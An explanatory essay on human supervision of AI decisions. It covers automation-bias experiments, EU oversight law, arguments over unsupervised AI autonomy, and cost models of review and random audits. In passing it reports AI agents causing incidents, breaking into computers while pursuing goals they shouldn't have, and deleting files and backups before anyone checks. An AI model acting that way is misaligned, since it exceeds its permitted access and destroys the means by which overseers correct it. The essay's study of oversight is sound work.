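In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and morals, along with a chatbot that ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some participants answered each question alone first. After consulting the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

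GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. Part of GPT-4o's advantage was lost before people had any advice to accept or reject. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right when given it in full. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. People had often asked a related question or left out a necessary detail, much as patients did when they described their symptoms to a chatbot.

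In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment and estimated that people gave the advice about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. GPT-4o alone got 88.4% right and people with GPT-4o got 85.1%, according to a Russian news report on the study, *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ* (Antipov, 2026). In a simulation, weighting the advice better recovered 2.6 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Llama.

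The same paper explains why agreement between a person and an AI system can mislead. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure of a fracture (odds of 4 to 1), and a program agrees based on exactly the same features of the X-ray. The doctor should still be 80% sure, because the program has added no new evidence. If the doctor treats the program's agreement as independent evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16 to 1, and the doctor is 94% sure. A supervisor who sees only the evidence the system used has the same problem, and will tend to miss whatever that evidence leaves out.

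### When the advice is wrong

People in ChatBench trusted good advice too little, but in other experiments people trusted bad advice too much. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced it in a 2010 review to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot to do.

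*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could say they didn't know. In one experiment, people without AI did so 44% of the time, and people who could ask for AI advice did so 3% of the time. Across all the groups with no bonus for accuracy, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, where it was measured, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

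The researchers had chosen the questions because the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong, so the fall in accuracy can't be used to estimate the effect of ordinary AI advice, which is often right. The participants also didn't know that the advice was bad, and someone whose chatbot usually gives good answers could reasonably trust it about a film. But some participants must have given up answers they would have got right, and hardly anyone declined to answer when the AI's answer was doubtful. Supervisors need to be able to decline, because the alternative to approving a doubtful decision is often to say "I can't tell" and pass it to someone else.

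A financial incentive helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder at each question, those with AI said they didn't know 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Without AI, people with the same incentive said they didn't know 41% of the time.

People with professional training also miss AI errors. In a simulation described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

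A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. All 44 could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of them the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors' diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than the others', after statistical adjustment. If the whole drop came from the three cases with errors, it was an average of about 28 points on those cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI and no group without the course, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none or whether the course helped.

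How often wrong AI advice misleads people depends on the task. In a pathology experiment, experts had to decide whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

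Doctors don't always adopt a model's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of real patients with notes by doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. This result doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

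### Why a fluent argument is hard to check

A reviewer can check a conclusion directly only if there is another way to find the answer. Otherwise the reviewer has to check the argument, which may take as long as working out the answer from scratch. In the ScaleLogic experiment, a model's solution to one puzzle contained about 50 assertions. At half a minute each, a careful reader would need about 25 minutes and would spend most of that time confirming correct steps.

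Reading for sense is much quicker, but an argument can make sense and still be wrong. In the office access problem from ProLong, suppose a model writes that Bob may use the HR portal because the portal is on the authorised list, he has completed the training, and the firm has confirmed his identity. Every sentence is plausible and the inference is correct, but the identity record names Carol, and a reviewer will find the error only by looking at that record. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the text contains nothing to look up. Readers also overlook an invalid step more easily when they already believe the conclusion, as psychologists found with syllogisms.

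People seem to check AI output less when checking matters more. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users become more likely to defer to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify. Fluent output also encourages deference because it lacks the usual signs of a confused writer, such as hesitation or bad grammar.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations, which should help a reviewer find the bad step, nor the system's stated confidence made a significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

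Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. How they responded depended heavily on the sources:

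| Situation | Doctor judged that a source supported the AI's answer | Doctor judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was sensible, because the AI's answer was right for 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated it saw support in the sources, and for 66% of the others. But a sign that is usually right makes people less careful when it is wrong. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues therefore can't show that the citations themselves changed the doctors' minds.

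A warning about a particular case seems to work better. In a 2026 trial, 72 doctors had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings were averaged from three other language models, so they amounted to a second opinion rather than a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. The trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the general accuracy figure. If the other models shared a blind spot with ChatGPT, they would also give its mistake a green light.

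A second opinion also has to be independent. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Clinicians scored 85% when the model gave its opinion first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without AI. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either team. The model was supposed to form its own view in both arrangements, but it didn't, so a doctor who asks such a model to check a diagnosis may get the same diagnosis back. In a sample of cases where clinicians went first, the model's list included all three of their initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first.

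### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

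The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions applies only to those based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee approves every refusal the software proposes, the bank could argue that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

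The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use a system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

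Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of it. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness isn't enough, since its doctors had studied how to evaluate AI output and still did worse with flawed advice. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

California adopted a law in September 2026 against dismissals decided by AI alone. Like the word "solely" in the GDPR, such a rule raises the question of how much human involvement is enough. A manager who signs 200 dismissals in an afternoon takes part in each decision but has only about a minute to review it.

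### Whether the rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Requiring oversight can then make things worse by giving government agencies a reason to adopt systems they couldn't otherwise defend. When a system fails, the employee who approved the decision is blamed, although managers and developers had more control over the outcome.

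Green wants an agency to justify using the system at all, and to produce evidence that the planned supervision works, before it deploys the system. The public or its representatives would then review that justification. He doesn't propose removing human supervisors.

One reply is that supervision has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may want a person to hear their objection and take responsibility for the answer, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep a right of appeal, but it doesn't support claims that a system is safe because a human approves its decisions. Another reply is that people do catch some errors. The dermatologists rejected 23 of 25 wrong answers when they saw no supporting source, and an agency that stopped requiring human supervision would lose corrections like these.

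The experiments support Green's doubts about supervisors who have little time and no independent information, but also show that supervision can work when people know the task better than the machine does. None of the experiments tests his claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems. Agencies could collect the evidence he demands, though. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display and counting how many the screeners miss. An agency could plant known errors among an AI system's decisions in the same way, as long as it removed them before they took effect.

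## The argument against unsupervised decisions

If supervisors miss many errors, an organisation might save their time and let the system decide alone. Or it might stop using the system wherever an error would matter. Critics of AI who favour the second course often rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Current AI systems do not deduce reliably.
2. Their decisions fail when circumstances change.
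3. A system should decide alone only if it deduces reliably and its decisions hold up when circumstances change.

Therefore, current AI systems should not decide alone, meaning that no decision of theirs should take effect before a person has reviewed it.

The argument is valid as long as "reliably" means the same thing in the first and third premises. If it means "without mistakes", the first premise is true of every system and every person, and the third requires perfection. If it means "with few enough mistakes for the task", the third premise is plausible, but critics have to show that the first is true for each task. The first two premises are also generalisations, like "birds fly", about a whole class of systems. If they are only meant to be usually true, the argument is defeasible, and good evidence about a particular system can defeat it.

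### Gary Marcus and the recall of agents

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for the first two premises for decades. In an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he describes a 1998 experiment in which neural networks trained to copy even numbers written in binary failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks learned to end every answer in 0 and turned 1111 into 1110. The training examples fitted both "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0", just as the CoinRun levels fitted two goals. This is a failure of induction, so it supports the second premise better than the first.

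In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), Marcus argued that agents mimic the words people use when doing a task without understanding what it means to, say, delete a database. He also argued that errors can build up when a task has many steps. He said agents might still be reliable in very narrow uses, and he expected better ones to save people a great deal of time eventually.

Marcus's position hardened in autumn 2026. After incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Marcus (2026) called in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* for companies to withdraw such agents until they can fix them, like cars with defective brakes. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he also thinks self-regulation and the White House's safety framework are insufficient.

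This conclusion is narrower than the one in the argument because it is temporary and leaves out systems with one fixed job. Two weeks earlier, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), Marcus had cited an Axios report of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. Calculating a failure rate from that count would require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. The incidents are also weak evidence of bad deduction, because an agent that breaks into a computer may be reasoning well towards a goal it shouldn't have.

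### Mitchell and colleagues on full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on control instead of logic. It ranks systems on five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it picks tools; and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

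The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, considered how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as how much help a system can give, increase with autonomy. But a wrong answer that would only mislead a reader at the lowest level of autonomy can cause a series of wrong actions at higher levels. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that people can override. Their evidence comes from earlier research and product marketing, so it shows how harm could happen but not how often it does.

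Their conclusion doesn't cover every unsupervised decision. The system that screens for diabetic retinopathy gives results without a doctor, but it is far from fully autonomous because it can't write code. Coding agents are harder to classify. One passage defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the ranking of levels leaves out the condition about constraints. A coding agent confined to one folder would therefore be fully autonomous under the ranking but not under that passage's definition.

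### What the review of reasoning failures claims

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, review several hundred studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025. They sort failures by the kind of reasoning involved: informal (such as social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world). They also sort them by kind of failure:

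| Kind of failure | What it means | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Comes from the model's design or training and affects many tasks | Combining two facts that the model handles correctly one at a time |
| Application-specific | Affects one domain | Working out what another person believes |
| Robustness | Results change with minor variations | A different answer after someone reorders the options |

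The review's definition of a reasoning failure covers any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness, so it is much broader than invalid deduction. One failure classed as fundamental in the review is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". The model has to recall the fact from its training, so this doesn't show that it would fail to draw the inference from a premise in its prompt.

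Song and colleagues come closest to the argument's conclusion when they write that models are not fully ready for real-world decisions that involve ethics. More generally, they want models to "fail better", in ways that people can see and recover from. They don't try to settle whether models really reason, and they acknowledge that the research may over-represent some failures.

Song says only that building bigger models is unlikely to resolve all the failures, but others have drawn stronger conclusions. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus takes the review as a reason to look for alternatives to language models. He discloses that Goodman once worked at his company. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute says that researchers have basically found the limits of transformers, and that people should rely less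 on AI to check AI. The review catalogues failures without estimating how common they are, so it can't show that a particular system fails too often to decide alone.

### Whether current systems deduce reliably

The best objection to the first premise is that many of the documented failures no longer occur. Reasoning models now reliably solve short logic problems and show much less bias towards believable conclusions, and proof checkers catch invalid steps. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had worked on for weeks, and called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction". Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

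Marcus replies that ordinary software deserves most of the credit. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose source code leaked in March 2026. Its central file is 3,167 lines long and has 486 branch points, written as if-then rules in the style of early AI. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites an estimate that 98.4% of the product's code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

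The number of lines doesn't show which part does the difficult work. But even if Marcus is right about which part deserves the credit, his reply weakens the first premise. That premise is about systems, and a model together with a checker is a system, so if the combination deduces reliably, the premise is false for that system. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls adding rules a starting point, and notes that one successful combined system was built for a single purpose.

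Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, takes a similar view. He and his son Varin argue mathematically that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity. But he accepts that components around a model can partly make up for this limit, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg.

The first premise is therefore most plausible when a model makes a long deduction and nothing checks its steps. That still covers many decisions, because people rarely write their rules and facts in a form that a program can check.

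### Whether limits on use solve the problem of change

The strongest objection to the second premise is that a system faces fewer changes in circumstances if its operator restricts where it may act. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, describe businesses already doing this, giving agents more capabilities while restricting where they may use them.

Restricting a system to an operating domain only helps if something recognises the cases that fall outside it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases fall outside the domain, and the system recognises 190 of these and passes them to a person. It treats the other ten as ordinary cases and gets five wrong. If it also makes about one error on the ordinary cases, five of its six errors come from outside the domain, and testing it only on ordinary cases would miss most of its errors.

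An agent that may visit any website and use any tool hardly has a domain to restrict, so the second premise applies best to the agents Marcus wants to recall. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores don't establish flexible competence in new surroundings. They wrote in February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That result weakens their case, but playing games where a mistake only wastes moves is still very different from handling a customer's bank account.

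### Simple rules and expert judgement

The third premise sets a standard that many people would not meet. People accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable, and they get tired. Psychologists have also known for decades that a simple formula can often predict better than an expert.

Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He looked at some 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical rules predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and found almost none in which the clinicians did better. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such studies and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Compared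 with the rules, the experts did worse when they had interviewed the person.

Rules do well partly because they are consistent, with a formula giving the same answer every time it is applied to the same facts. Language models aren't necessarily this consistent, since rewording a question can change their answers. Grove's results therefore support letting a tested formula decide, but they provide little evidence about whether to rely on a chatbot's opinion.

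Meehl also recognised that a formula can miss relevant facts. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor then breaks a leg. Anybody who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. This is the qualification problem again, and a good reason to let people overrule a system. But Meehl warned that people think they see such exceptions more often than they occur, and later research found that experts who may overrule a formula usually do worse than the formula alone.

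In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus rejects the comparison with people, writing that nobody wants a machine that forgets to carry the one just because people sometimes do. That is a good reason to use a calculator for sums, but it is less persuasive when the alternative to the machine is a tired clerk, because the machine should then be judged against the clerk's error rate.

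### Why equal error rates can mean unequal risks

Even if a machine and a person make errors equally often, the machine's errors may be more dangerous. Suppose each of 100 clinics has a 1% chance of misreading a new dosing rule. If the clinics' doctors err independently, an average of one clinic will get it wrong, and the chance that more than five will is only about 1 in 1,900. If all 100 clinics use copies of one model, the average is still one clinic, but there is a 1% chance that every clinic gets it wrong.

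Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. People also make correlated errors, for example when doctors learned from the same outdated textbook. But shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in under two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many drivers.

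Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as an argument for human control, but the people also needed a second source of information, because an officer who could see only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it.

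A person who is unsure can ask a colleague, and a system can do something similar by declining doubtful cases, as the retinopathy software does with poor photographs. Dir.bg reports that most popular chatbots seldom decline to answer when they are uncertain, possibly because declining would make them seem less convincing. Expressed doubt is useful only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, its operator can't use that confidence to choose which cases to check.

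Some harm is easy to reverse, such as a wrong charge that a shop can refund, but a patient may not recover from a wrong dose. An agent that acts quickly can also make a reversible mistake permanent, for example by deleting a file and then its backup before anyone checks.

A person or a company also has to answer for the harm a model causes. A doctor can lose a licence and a driver can go to prison, but a model can't be punished in any way that matters to the victim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a bereavement fare, and ordered the airline to pay compensation. Liability is harder to assign when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third gives it access to customers' accounts.

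### Reasons to allow more autonomy

Michael Abràmoff, an eye specialist who founded the company behind the retinopathy system, defends unsupervised decisions in medicine because many patients otherwise get no decision. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf, Abràmoff and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes received either an immediate eye examination by the system or a referral to a specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. A doctor's greater skill would not help the 78% who did not see one in that time. Abràmoff has also argued that the makers of such systems should accept liability for the systems' diagnoses.

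Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, so putting a driver back behind the wheel could make the cars more dangerous if that driver intervened at the wrong moments.

Some people go further and defend full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues cite the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who has argued that an artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous. If so, anyone trying to build one is already working towards full autonomy. Supporters of that goal expect economic gains and help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. The expected benefits would count against this reply only if they came from the autonomy itself, since a supervised system might also help to reduce hunger.

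### Expected harm with and without review

This calculation uses invented numbers to show when review is worth its cost. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 requests to renew a prescription. Each wrong renewal does $2,000 of harm on average. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong renewals but also refuses 2% of the right ones, and each wrong refusal costs the patient $50 in trouble and delay. Each review costs $5 in reviewer time.

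If the system is wrong 1% of the time, it makes 100 wrong renewals, which cost $200,000 without review. With review, 40 wrong renewals remain ($80,000), 198 patients get a wrong refusal ($9,900) and the reviewers' time costs $50,000, for a total of about $140,000. The last column of the table is for the case where the system marks a tenth of requests as doubtful, these include 70% of its errors, and reviewers look only at those requests.

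| System's error rate | No review | Review of every request | Review of doubtful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $140,000 | $122,000 |
| 0.2% | $40,000 | $76,000 | $29,000 |

Reviewing every request saves money when the system is wrong 1% of the time but loses money at 0.2%. Reviewing only the doubtful requests is cheapest at both rates, but it depends entirely on how well the system identifies its own likely errors. Full review becomes worthwhile even at 0.2% when errors do more harm. If each wrong renewal costs $20,000, for example, no review costs $400,000 and full review about $220,000.

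The table also assumes that errors are scattered. Suppose instead that a software update could make the system wrongly renew 1,000 prescriptions without marking any as doubtful. That would cost $2 million. Reviewers who see every request would soon notice, perhaps after 20 wrong renewals had got through. At the lower error rate, full review then becomes the cheapest choice if the chance of such a failure is above about 2.4%. Hardly anyone knows this probability for a real system, because if the failure hasn't happened yet, there are no past cases to estimate it from.

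Random audits protect against this kind of failure with less work. If a tenth of renewals are wrong and an auditor recognises 60% of errors, checking 50 renewals at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Permission that depends on the task

One view, between a general ban and general permission, is that a system should be allowed to decide alone only in tasks where someone has measured its reliability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) supports part of this view by treating autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so that even a very capable agent can be required to ask for approval. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operating the agent to only observing it.

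Measuring reliability takes more cases than people tend to expect. If a system gets all of $n$ representative cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate a run of $n$ successes would happen 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. In Utah, where doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals, even a perfect record would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the operator should test again after each update, with the same harness and kinds of cases as in actual use.

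A good average isn't enough either. The operator needs to state the operating domain, make the system hand over cases it doubts, and limit how much harm it can do before somebody notices. The three uses below differ a great deal in these respects:

| Condition | Retinopathy screening | Prescription renewals in Utah | Open-ended agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis | 192 drugs, renewals only | Almost none |
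| Measured reliability | Trial with 900 patients | Early review by the company's own doctors | Tests on a small share of possible tasks |
| Doubtful cases | Gives no result for poor photographs | Passes them to a clinician | Depends on the product |
| Limit on harm | Another screening within 12 months | Supply for at most 90 days | Depends on its accounts and permissions |

This approach favours tasks whose results are easy to measure. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who argues that AI has made it much cheaper to generate things but not to verify them. Catalini expects that whether work is automated will depend increasingly on whether people can measure it. An organisation can count how many renewals a doctor would reverse, but it would struggle to count how often an agent gave a grieving customer bad advice. It may be tempted to measure how quickly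 the agent replied instead.
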